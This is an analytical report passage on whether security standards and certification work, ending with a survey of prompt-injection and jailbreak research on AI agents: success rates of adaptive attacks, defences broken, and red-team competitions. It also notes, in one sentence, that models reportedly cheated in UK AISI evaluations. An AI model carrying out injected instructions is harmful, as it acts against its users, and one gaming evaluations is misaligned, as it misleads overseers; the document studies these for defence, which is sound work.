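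New York's officials rejected two concerns because the city already did more than the tax standard required. One concern was that the standard didn't say which records to consult in a background check, which the researchers had rated as an extremely high risk. The city collected records from everywhere a person had lived or worked. The standard's weakness remains, and although it does little harm in New York, an agency that does only the minimum would get less protection.

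### Requirements that can make security worse

An audit of this kind compares a standard with what the researchers think it should require, not with what organisations would do without it. Two-thirds of the concerns (100 of 148) were under-defined processes or ambiguous specifications. A company that meets a vague requirement carelessly gains little, but it is usually no worse off than without the standard. These concerns are therefore reasons to expect a small benefit from compliance rather than harm.

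One of the more worrying concerns was the tax standard's requirement that staff change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write the new ones down near their desks. The researchers concluded that the tax authority had forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made on their own.

The payment-card standard contained two extra checks that applied only to companies with wireless scanning or automated monitoring. A company without these controls passed the checks automatically, so a manager worried about failing could choose not to install them. The researchers rated this as a low risk because neither control would have made much difference.

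Large fines can have a similar effect. The grid standard required companies to keep 90 days of logs, although intruders can stay in a network for years. The grid expert said most operators didn't want to send their logs to a separate system for longer storage, because attackers could exploit the extra device and the regulator could fine them over it. He added that the regulator fined companies even for violations they reported themselves, which discouraged them from looking for problems or sharing what they found.

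Mistakes can also spread from one standard to another. Of the 81 concerns found in the tax standard, 40 were in a section copied from old versions of SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue on which the planned AI overlays are based. NIST had since updated the catalogue twice, but the copied text remained in force. An AI standard that borrows controls from older documents could repeat their faults.

The researchers struggled to report their findings. They contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The organisations that catalogue software vulnerabilities told them that a flaw in a standard was outside their remit. The payment-card council was more responsive. Its working group had already adopted one recommendation for the next version, which would apply the rules to a company's whole network instead of only the part that holds card data. Standards bodies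 can make corrections like this without waiting for an impact evaluation, and finding obvious mistakes is probably the best use of a line-by-line audit.

### The same method applied to AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to three documents about AI: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which gives general guidance on managing AI risks; the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator; and the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a European Union checklist for ethical AI. The paper is a preprint, first posted in February 2025 and revised that July, and is marked as work in progress.

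Five researchers read the documents between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Their agreement was high, with alphas of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.90. Four industry experts then checked a subset weighted towards the more serious concerns, and the researchers kept a concern from it only if at least three experts accepted it. The researchers excluded 12 concerns because of the experts' objections. For example, they had thought the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer was too vague to enforce, but the experts pointed out that a company could document the consultation.

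High agreement shows that the five readers applied their categories consistently, but not that the categories match the weaknesses attackers use. Five doctors who all wrongly believed that cold air causes influenza would also agree closely about which patients were at risk.

The choice of documents also limits what the audit can show. The ICO's toolkit is meant to protect personal data and ALTAI is meant to promote trustworthy AI, so neither is a security standard. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they are criticising organisations' reliance on the documents for security, not how well the documents serve their original purposes. That criticism is fair if many organisations do rely on them in this way. But some of the concerns have little to do with attackers. Those about ALTAI include users' unrealistic expectations of AI systems and the lack of a consistent definition of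 fairness.

### Scoring one concern

Each concern $i$ receives a probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and a severity, which the formula calls impact, from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Its risk score is the product:

$$RS_i = \text{Probability}_i \times \text{Impact}_i$$

One of the concerns about the NIST framework is that the term "acceptable limits" has no definition, so two developers could set very different limits and both claim to follow the guidance. Suppose a researcher thinks that this is likely to cause trouble (4) and that the trouble would be moderate (2). These ratings are invented, but the calculation is the paper's:

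$$RS = 4 \times 2 = 8$$

A colleague who thinks trouble would be only occasional (3) gets a score of 6, while another who agrees that it is likely but expects critical damage (3) gets 12. Data on attacks can't settle the disagreement, because the researchers estimated both numbers from experience. In the earlier audit, experts and researchers rated the same concerns, and the researchers thought trouble was significantly more likely than the experts did for both the tax and the grid standards.

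Multiplying the ratings creates another problem, because the numbers only rank the categories. A catastrophe rated unlikely ($1 \times 4$) gets the same score as a trivial fault rated likely ($4 \times 1$), though most companies would much rather have the trivial fault.

The paper then assigns each concern a risk level, but it gives two conflicting rules for doing so. A likely concern of moderate severity is a moderate risk in the paper's risk matrix but a high risk under its written formula. The undefined "acceptable limits" would therefore count as a serious gap under the formula but not under the matrix.

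### What the 69.23% means

The paper's most striking claim is that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The figure is the framework's Compliance-Security Gap Percentage:

$$CSGP = \frac{\text{concerns rated high or extremely high}}{\text{all concerns}} \times 100$$

The researchers found 78 faults in the framework and considered 31% of them serious. The percentage doesn't measure how many of the risks to AI systems the framework deals with, and the calculation leaves out what the framework does well.

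The percentage can therefore fall when the framework gets slightly worse and rise when it gets better. A figure of 69.23% corresponds to 54 serious concerns out of 78. If NIST added 22 trivial ambiguities to the text, the figure would fall to 54%, whereas fixing only the 24 less serious concerns would raise it to 100%.

The paper's own counts don't match its percentages either. It reports 19 extremely high and 30 high risks for the NIST framework, which make 49 out of 78, or 62.8%. A later passage gives yet another figure, 56.41%. The other two documents have similar discrepancies:

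| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Share from these counts | Reported CSGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

The two rules for assigning risk levels might explain the difference between the last two columns. The written formula counts likely concerns of moderate severity as high but the matrix doesn't, so the columns would match if the three documents had five, four and five such concerns. Whatever the cause, the shares calculated from the counts are almost identical, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that the ICO toolkit has a larger gap than the NIST framework.

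### Two scores that measure concentration

The other headline result is that ALTAI has the highest "vulnerability to attack vectors". To get it, Madhavan and colleagues first calculate how much each root cause $c$ contributes to a document's total risk score:

$$RCVS_c = \frac{\text{risk scores of the concerns with cause } c}{\text{risk scores of all concerns}}$$

These shares must add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of root causes, regardless of the document's content. ALTAI's concerns have three root causes, so its average is 0.33. The NIST framework and the ICO toolkit each have four, so their averages are 0.25. The paper presents ALTAI's higher average as a sign of weakness, but any document with three root causes would have the same average.

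The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each root cause's share of the risk by its share of the number of concerns, and adds up the results:

$$AVPI = \sum_c \left( \frac{\text{concerns with cause } c}{\text{all concerns}} \times RCVS_c \right)$$

If concerns with different causes have similar average scores, the two shares are almost equal and the index is close to the sum of their squares. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. ALTAI has 19 under-defined processes, five ambiguous specifications and four data vulnerabilities, which gives

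$$\left(\frac{19}{28}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{5}{28}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{4}{28}\right)^2 \approx 0.51$$

This matches the index the paper reports, as do the results of the same calculation for the NIST framework (0.29) and the ICO toolkit (0.30). The index therefore shows that most of ALTAI's faults are of one kind. A standard with a single harmless ambiguity would score 1, the worst possible result. The paper's discussion also gives an index of 4.23 for ALTAI, which the formula can't produce.

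These problems don't invalidate the 136 individual concerns, which could still help anyone revising the documents. But the scores don't indicate how often attackers would succeed against an organisation that followed the guidance. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) cites earlier work that found the same weakness throughout the field, where hardly any security metric has solid theory or evidence for the correlation it claims.

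The incidents in the paper don't supply the missing evidence. Those in its discussion of the NIST framework include the theft of data from the health insurer Anthem, a leak of customers' data at Cloudflare and a fatal Uber self-driving car crash that involved no attacker. All of the incidents in that discussion happened before NIST published the framework in January 2023, so none of the companies could have been following it.

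### More precise requirements

Madhavan and colleagues recommend that standards replace general principles with prescriptive controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly calls for standards with "adoptable, measurable, and technically grounded specifications". It adds that standards should closely track changing threats because AI capabilities are evolving quickly.

Precise requirements are easier to audit, but they can require the wrong thing. The rule on changing passwords was specific, measurable and enforceable, yet it made security worse. A vague instruction to manage passwords well would have let a sensible organisation ignore the outdated practice. Prescriptive controls therefore need a quick way to be corrected, but the grid expert expected the next revision of his standard to take years.

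The four root causes would help in assessing EN 304 223. Several of its provisions name the developer or the operator, so it avoids the passive wording that Stevens and colleagues often found, which leaves it unclear who must act. But a researcher would probably classify its requirement to withstand adversarial attacks as an ambiguous specification, and its duty to test before release as an under-defined process.

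Stevens and colleagues also recommend moving optional advice into a separate document, so that readers don't mistake it for protection they can rely on. They would probably object to EN 304 223, which lists its recommendations alongside its requirements.

### A flawed shop and the companies that certified it

Even a well-written standard offers little protection if assessors pass companies that ignore it. The payment-card industry is a good place to test whether assessors do this, because much of its checking is automated. Merchants can pay a scanning service to probe their websites from the outside, and the service certifies the sites that pass.

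Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop called BuggyCart with vulnerabilities they could switch on and off individually. They used it to test six scanning services, which charged from $250 to $2,995 a year. Most would certify a site with serious faults in its encryption or server configuration. Five of the six also broke the payment-card industry's guidelines for scanning.

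The researchers planted the flaws in this experiment, so they knew which flaws the assessors should find. In an ordinary audit, nobody can tell a sound company from one whose faults the assessor missed. The experiment shows that a merchant could obtain a certificate without fixing serious problems, but it covers only six services and one artificial shop, so it can't show what proportion of all certificates are wrong.

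The researchers also wrote a lightweight scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites. They found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This figure is less certain than the BuggyCart result because it depends on the accuracy of their scanner, although they report that it was more precise than w3af, an established open-source scanner. The figure doesn't separate sites that had passed a scan from sites that had never had one, so it isn't an error rate for certificates. It also counts violations rather than breaches, and some of these sites may have gone years without a successful attack.

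The payment-card council tested scanning services before approving them. In eWEEK's *Security Experts*, an undated article, a council representative named Russo called the test of their tools "arduous". He also said that the council wouldn't get involved if a certified merchant lost data, and that it had neither the means nor the intention to investigate assessors who had certified merchants with inadequate security. If that was still the policy when Rahaman and colleagues ran their experiment, a service had to do well in the council's test but risked little from the council if it later became lenient. The company being checked pays for the check, as with the website seals that Edelman studied, and a company that only wants to pass has no reason to complain about a lenient scanner.

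### Samples and the months between audits

Human assessors miss things too, even when they are careful, because they usually examine a sample. The version of the payment-card standard that Stevens and colleagues audited told assessors to select some of a company's systems and look for card data that it shouldn't have stored. Suppose a company has 100 systems, five of which contain such data, and the assessor picks 10 at random. The chance of missing all five is

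$$\frac{90 \times 89 \times 88 \times 87 \times 86}{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96} \approx 0.58$$

The company would pass this check more than half the time. Card numbers have a well-known format, so software could search every system for them. Stevens and colleagues recommended that the standard require such a search.

Organisations also know when the assessor is coming and can prepare in advance. A payment-card assessor said that organisations often put off fixing problems, then assign one or two full-time employees to the work for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a tax audit. Grid operators often spent a year preparing for an audit held every three years that lasted about a week.

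Some of this effort must improve security, but only a few of the improvements will last. A company that installs every outstanding patch in the month before its annual audit and then stops may be well protected on the day of the audit and fall months behind on patches before the next one. Its certificate stays valid all year, so an evaluator who counts attacks over that year will treat the company as compliant throughout.

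### How inaccurate certificates distort an evaluation

Unreliable certificates make it harder to find out whether a standard's controls work. Suppose the controls, when actually in place, halve successful attacks from 20 to 10 per 100 companies. If every certified company had them and no other company did, comparing certified with uncertified companies would show the full difference of 10 attacks per 100 companies.

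Now suppose that only 60% of the certified companies have working controls, because assessors missed the problems at the rest. Some companies also adopt the controls without seeking a certificate, so 20% of the uncertified group have them too. The attack rates per 100 companies are then:

$$\text{Certified: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 20 = 14$$

$$\text{Uncertified: } 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 20 = 18$$

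The difference has shrunk to four, even though the controls are as effective as before. That figure may be the right one for a government deciding whether to keep the certification scheme, provided that the scheme caused the difference in controls. But it would mislead a committee deciding which controls to require, because the committee might remove a useful control when the problem was the assessors. In a process evaluation, evaluators can distinguish ineffective controls from poor assessment by inspecting the controls at a sample of companies in both groups instead of relying on their certificates.

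### A similar test for AI assessors

The BuggyCart method would suit AI security standards and wouldn't require years of attack data. Researchers could build an AI assistant with a few deliberate violations of EN 304 223 and ask several assessors to examine it. The assistant might have an interface with no query limit, fail to log some user actions, and lack a test report for one release. The share of violations that each assessor found would directly measure how well that assessor checks.

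Assessors would probably differ more than the payment-card scanners did. Software can check whether a website uses an outdated form of encryption, but whether a developer has tested an assistant adequately against prompt injection is partly a matter of opinion, and the standard sets no pass mark. The test would also have to match what each certificate claims, because an assessor who certified the developer's management system under ISO/IEC 42001 could miss the unlimited interface and still have done the job correctly.

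## How defences fare once attackers adapt to them

Finding every fault in a test assistant would show only that an assessor can tell whether controls are in place. A control can be in place and work as designed, and still fail, because attackers choose their methods after the defender has chosen the control. Most experiments on this involve prompt injections or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse). Researchers can run these experiments on commercial models without harming anyone, so there is plenty of recent data.

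### Why a static test overstates protection

A developer that wants to show its assistant resists prompt injection might collect 1,000 published attacks, find that 300 of them work, and train the assistant until only 10 do. It could accurately report an attack success rate of 1%. But it trained and tested the assistant on the same attacks, so the figure is a poor guide to how the assistant handles new ones. Attackers who notice that the published attacks fail will write new ones. Keeping half the collection out of training and using it for the test would help a little, but those attacks would still have been written before the defence existed.

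Published attacks also become less effective over time. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists attack success rates from earlier papers on AI agents that operate a computer, including 98% on GPT-4o and 42.9% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. When its researchers reproduced four of the best-known techniques on newer models, all 40 attempts failed. Forty attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of up to about 7%, but the techniques had clearly lost most of their effectiveness. The researchers' own multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also failed in all 140 attempts that had a valid target.

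Attacks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents under controlled conditions, hijacked agents running GPT-5.4 58.1% of the time, although the earlier results alone might suggest that nobody could. The two sets of tests used different tasks and attacks, so the gap doesn't measure adaptation, but it shows how much a result depends on what the tester chose to try. Across the models tested in DTap, the success rate ranged from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2. A low success rate can also reflect a model's limitations rather than a defence. OSS-120B has weaker safety training, but attacks on it succeeded less often (30.9%) than attacks on the GPT models because it couldn't keep track of enough text and missed some of the malicious instructions.

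### Same model, new attacks

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, describes a cleaner comparison, which kept the model the same and changed the attacks. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and was then called the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff used AgentDojo, a public test from researchers at ETH Zurich that places an agent in simulated settings such as an office or a bank. While working on a legitimate task, the agent comes across text containing an attacker's instructions, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

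The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced models. They developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. That attack therefore can't have worked merely by exploiting quirks of the tasks it was designed on. The new attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three settings.

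A developer could have met EN 304 223's testing provision with the 11% result alone.

CAISI also looked at what happens when attackers can try more than once. The average success rate for five malicious tasks was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never fail:

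$$1 - 0.43^{25} \approx 1$$

An average of only 80% means some tasks remained very difficult even with repetition. An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts 93% of the time, and one with a 1% chance would do so 22% of the time. A test that allows one attempt makes both look fairly harmless. Such a test is reasonable only if real attackers also get one attempt, which is unlikely when the attack is an email that costs almost nothing to send.

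### Twelve published defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 defences that other researchers had published. They kept to each original paper's evaluation method where they could, but chose the adaptive attack they thought most likely to work. They used automated methods that revise an attack after each failure, and also ran an online competition with over 500 participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

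| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | Every case tested |
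| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag attacks | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden check on incoming text | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

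AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Keeping MELON's design hidden from attackers lowered their success rate from 95% to 76%, which suggests that secrecy gives some protection, but much less than a company relying on it would want.

In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human contestants broke every scenario, but a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it.

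The results refute any claim that one of these defences is enough on its own. They are weaker evidence on whether the defences are worth having, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't study how hard each defence was to break. A defence that turned a one-minute attack into a day's work on expensive hardware would still appear in the table as broken. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers, and they warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed from one defence to the next.

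### Results on 2026 models

Developers have since trained their models against adaptive attacks, and success rates have fallen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and UK AISI. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. To succeed, participants usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user.

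Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker would need about 200 attempts for each success against Opus and about 12 against Gemini. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause. However, the rule about concealment lowered the rates, because an attack that caused harm but left a visible clue counted as a failure.

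Attacks that beat a difficult model often worked on others too. When the researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the attacks worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that buyers could use such comparisons to choose a model. That seems right, and the choice of model may matter more to an operator than several of the controls in a standard.

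OpenAI's results show how quickly a set of attacks can lose its value as a test. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, replayed human attacks from the same competition against GPT-5.6, and the model resisted all but one, which the scoring system had misjudged. They then let GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to attack other models, adapt its attacks in the same scenarios, and it succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. GPT-Red had already found more working attacks than the human contestants against an older model, GPT-5.1, so people no longer have the clear lead that Nasr and colleagues reported. It also achieved all three of its goals against a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

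The 4% is OpenAI's own figure, and the company had also used GPT-Red to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. The test therefore shares a weakness with static tests, because the model had already been trained on this attacker's methods. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a different attacking model against GPT-5.6-Terra, from the same family. The training raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. Without further training, the same attacker reached only 7.3% against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family. The researchers couldn't afford to train it against Sol, which costs considerably more to query. Sol's resistance to an attacker who could afford that training is therefore unknown, although the price was itself a barrier.

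Google DeepMind's researchers varied the strength of the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, wrote 100 scenarios and set a team of 16 AI agents to attack each one. The agents could try up to 320 attacks per scenario between them, and the attack counted as a success if any one of these worked. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the agents succeeded:

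| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who tested Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have found no successful attacks. With a stronger attacker and more tries, the success rate against the same model rises to 34%. So an adaptive test can also go out of date, and its result means little unless the report names the attacker and its budget.

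Experience also helped the attackers. In one comparison, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no information about earlier successes and broke 65% of the scenarios within 150 tries. When it could keep a record of what had worked in previous scenarios, it broke 95%.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a finished product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' safety classifiers and other external defences. The attacker's goals were also harmless, so the models couldn't block an attack by detecting a dangerous action. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with its normal external defences on and succeeded in six scenarios within 25 tries. The only publicly available adaptive attacker they could run for comparison succeeded in two.

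The percentages in these studies also measure different things. OpenAI's 4% is the average success rate for single attempts, whereas Google's 34% is the chance of at least one success in up to 320 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be about 64%.

Jailbreaks show a similar pattern at lower rates. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the best attack method worked for 5.0% of harmful requests on Claude Fable 5, 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Nearly all the successes came from adaptive attacks, usually within the first one or two revisions, so further revisions added little. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5, which is a reason to retest each new version.

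### Defences that make attacks take longer

Attackers' success rate can stay at 100% while each success takes much more effort. UK AISI measures this effort by timing its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

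UK AISI measured the 40-fold increase in jailbreak time only for requests about biological misuse, and reports rising times only for certain models and kinds of request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the increase as an example of general progress and doesn't mention biology in that passage. Davies describes a model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gains to the effort developers put into the category that worried them most, and not to more intelligent models, since capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

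UK AISI found a jailbreak in every system it tested. At £100 an hour, increasing the time needed to find one from about ten minutes to seven hours raises the cost from about £17 to £700. That would deter a casual attacker, but probably not a group that had spent months planning an attack. If the jailbreak works for many requests and its finder shares it, others can use it at almost no cost until the developer blocks it.

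Longer attacks give a developer more chances to notice them. Someone who spends seven hours probing a model makes many failed attempts, and a developer who is monitoring for them can suspend the account. An operator that complies with EN 304 223 but doesn't analyse its logs might get no benefit from attacks taking longer.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no general jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their attacks on the first two models failed up to $14,000, which doesn't show that an attacker who spent that much would succeed. Such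 estimates are still more useful to a buyer or a standards committee than a statement that every model can be broken.

### Ordinary controls and human attackers

Standards also ask for older controls, such as restricting administrators' privileges or keeping an inventory of software. Much of the available evidence for these is professional opinion. *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 30 security professionals rated the 20 controls on a widely used list from the Center for Internet Security. The most common rating for every control was "effective" or "very effective". When asked to choose up to three controls as the most effective, they disagreed so much that none received more than seven votes.

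A committee can't tell from answers like these which controls to keep. Respondents also showed a slight tendency to rate controls more highly if they thought organisations rarely used them. The researchers suggest that people may expect more from controls whose failings they haven't yet experienced.

*Control effectiveness* (Erola, Axon and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same Oxford researchers, took a more direct approach. It used a capture-the-flag exercise, in which organisers hide markers, or flags, in a computer system and participants try to break in and collect them. The paper concerns the risk that remains after an organisation has installed its controls, which Erola and colleagues note is important as demand for cyber-insurance rises. In such an exercise, organisers can give several people the same obstacle and observe who gets past it and how long they take. They also know about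 every attempt, whereas a company knows only about the attacks it detects.

Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues (2023) want to use such exercises to estimate the risk of compromise. They argue that existing estimates rely on historical data or on technical assessments, such as the number and severity of the flaws in a network. An experiment could instead compare the same network with and without a control. Suppose the organisers assigned teams at random, and eight of ten broke in without the control and three of ten with it. The difference would be due to either the control or chance, and with so few teams, chance would remain a serious possibility.

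*The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* points out that traditional capture-the-flag events rarely aim to measure how human attackers perform or think, and recommends controlled experiments with professional red teams instead. Participants also know that a way in exists, have no fear of arrest and go home after a day or two. A real attacker might be a criminal who gives up sooner or a spy who stays for a year. The exercises are therefore better suited to comparing how long two controls delay people than to predicting how many companies will suffer a breach. An AI developer could use the same design by giving matched groups of attackers two versions of an agent that differ in one control.

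### Attackers who keep using what works

Contestants and red teamers adapt because they have been asked to beat a particular defence, but many criminals have less reason to. Developing a new exploit (a way to take advantage of a particular flaw) takes a lot of work up front, so an attacker with one that works will put off replacing it. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022) tests this idea on two million attack signatures, the traces by which security software recognises an attack. Allodi, Massacci and Williams found that mass attackers tended to use one exploit for each version of a program, preferred flaws that were easy to exploit, and were slow to take up new ones.

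A hypothetical example shows when such an attacker would switch. A gang earns £10,000 a month from an old exploit. A new one would cost £30,000 to develop and bring in £12,000 a month for a year. Switching would raise the gang's income by £24,000 over the year, which is less than the development cost, so it keeps using the old exploit. Then half of its targets adopt a standard whose controls block the old exploit, and its income falls to £5,000 a month. If the new exploit gets past those controls, switching would now raise the gang's income by £84,000 over the year, so it develops the new exploit. The standard will seem to work very well until the new exploit is ready, and an evaluator who stops counting attacks too early will overestimate the standard's benefit.

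Cheaper development has the same effect as a new standard. If AI tools cut the development cost from £30,000 to £10,000, the gang would switch even if its targets had changed nothing.

When British banks introduced chip and PIN in the mid-2000s, forging a card for use in a British shop became much harder. Fraudsters increasingly turned to phone and internet purchases, where nobody checks the chip. Chip and PIN worked as intended in shops, but counting only fraud in shops would have exaggerated its benefit.

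*Using Threat Intelligence to Assess the Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls*, a report from the insurer Canopius, looks for a similar change in cyber-attacks. Insurers often require customers to have a minimum set of controls. The analysts collected 20,812 observations of attack techniques from 2019 to 2023 and sorted them into 194 types using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The protection from the minimum controls declined significantly over the period, and the analysts suggest that attackers were finding ways around the controls.

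Attackers adapting to the controls could produce this trend, but so could other changes. Investigators may have become better at spotting unusual techniques, or may have written more about them because the common ones were no longer news. The evidence for adaptation would be stronger if techniques had shifted more among attackers whose targets had the controls than among those whose targets didn't.

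Attackers who target many ordinary companies seem to adapt slowly while their old methods still make money. A basic control can protect a company from them for years, particularly if many other companies lack it. Attackers who want something from one particular victim, or whose usual method has stopped working, have good reason to adapt at once. The experiments on AI models show what these attackers can achieve when they try, not how soon ordinary criminals will do the same. But AI systems can now do much of the searching for new methods, and the effort of developing them was the work-averse attacker's main reason to wait.

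### How fast attacks improve and standards change

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) dates the rounds of Gray Swan's competition to the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. EN 304 223 went from a draft in September 2025 to a national publication deadline in September 2026. If the draft had listed the best attacks known at the time, the list would have been several rounds out of date by that deadline.

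Attackers' abilities have changed at least as quickly. UK AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length that leading models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the institute had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did significantly better than that trend.

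ETSI published the specification behind EN 304 223 in April 2025, about 17 months before the national deadline. If the length of task doubled every 4.7 months throughout, it grew about 12-fold in that time:

$$2^{17/4.7} \approx 12$$

With a doubling time of 8 months, growth would be a little over fourfold. None of the 13 principles in the standard changed because of it.

These estimates are rough. UK AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that without this limit, the models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a figure. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, so it can't tell where the newest models would begin to fail. In July 2026 UK AISI also reported that models had cheated in its evaluations, which would inflate scores wherever testers missed it. Simpler measures also show improvement, however.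 Computer Weekly reports that models completed about half of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier.

One of the institute's exercises simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human 20 hours. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. At £100 an hour, the human's labour would cost £2,000. If a model could do the same work for £200, attacking a company with that network would become ten times cheaper, even if the company's controls, its certificate and the standard stayed the same. Criminals who couldn't previously have found anyone with the skill would benefit even more.

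Basic controls still stop attackers who haven't changed their methods, so a committee doesn't have to rewrite its standard every time attackers adapt to a defence. But an assessor's idea of an adequate test does go out of date. ETSI could define an adequate test in TS 104 216, its guide to evaluation, by naming the kind of attacker a tester must use, the number of attempts that attacker gets and the date a result expires. ETSI's committee can revise the guide without a national vote because it is a Technical Specification.

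## Insurance claims and surveys of firms certified under Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to stop attacks that use common tools and need little skill. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), NCSC official Anne W recalls that the centre's forerunner, CESG, had been investigating attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and CESG judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped them from getting further. Studying past attacks is a sensible way to choose controls, but CESG studied only victims, so its investigation couldn't show how often attackers succeed against organisations that have all five.

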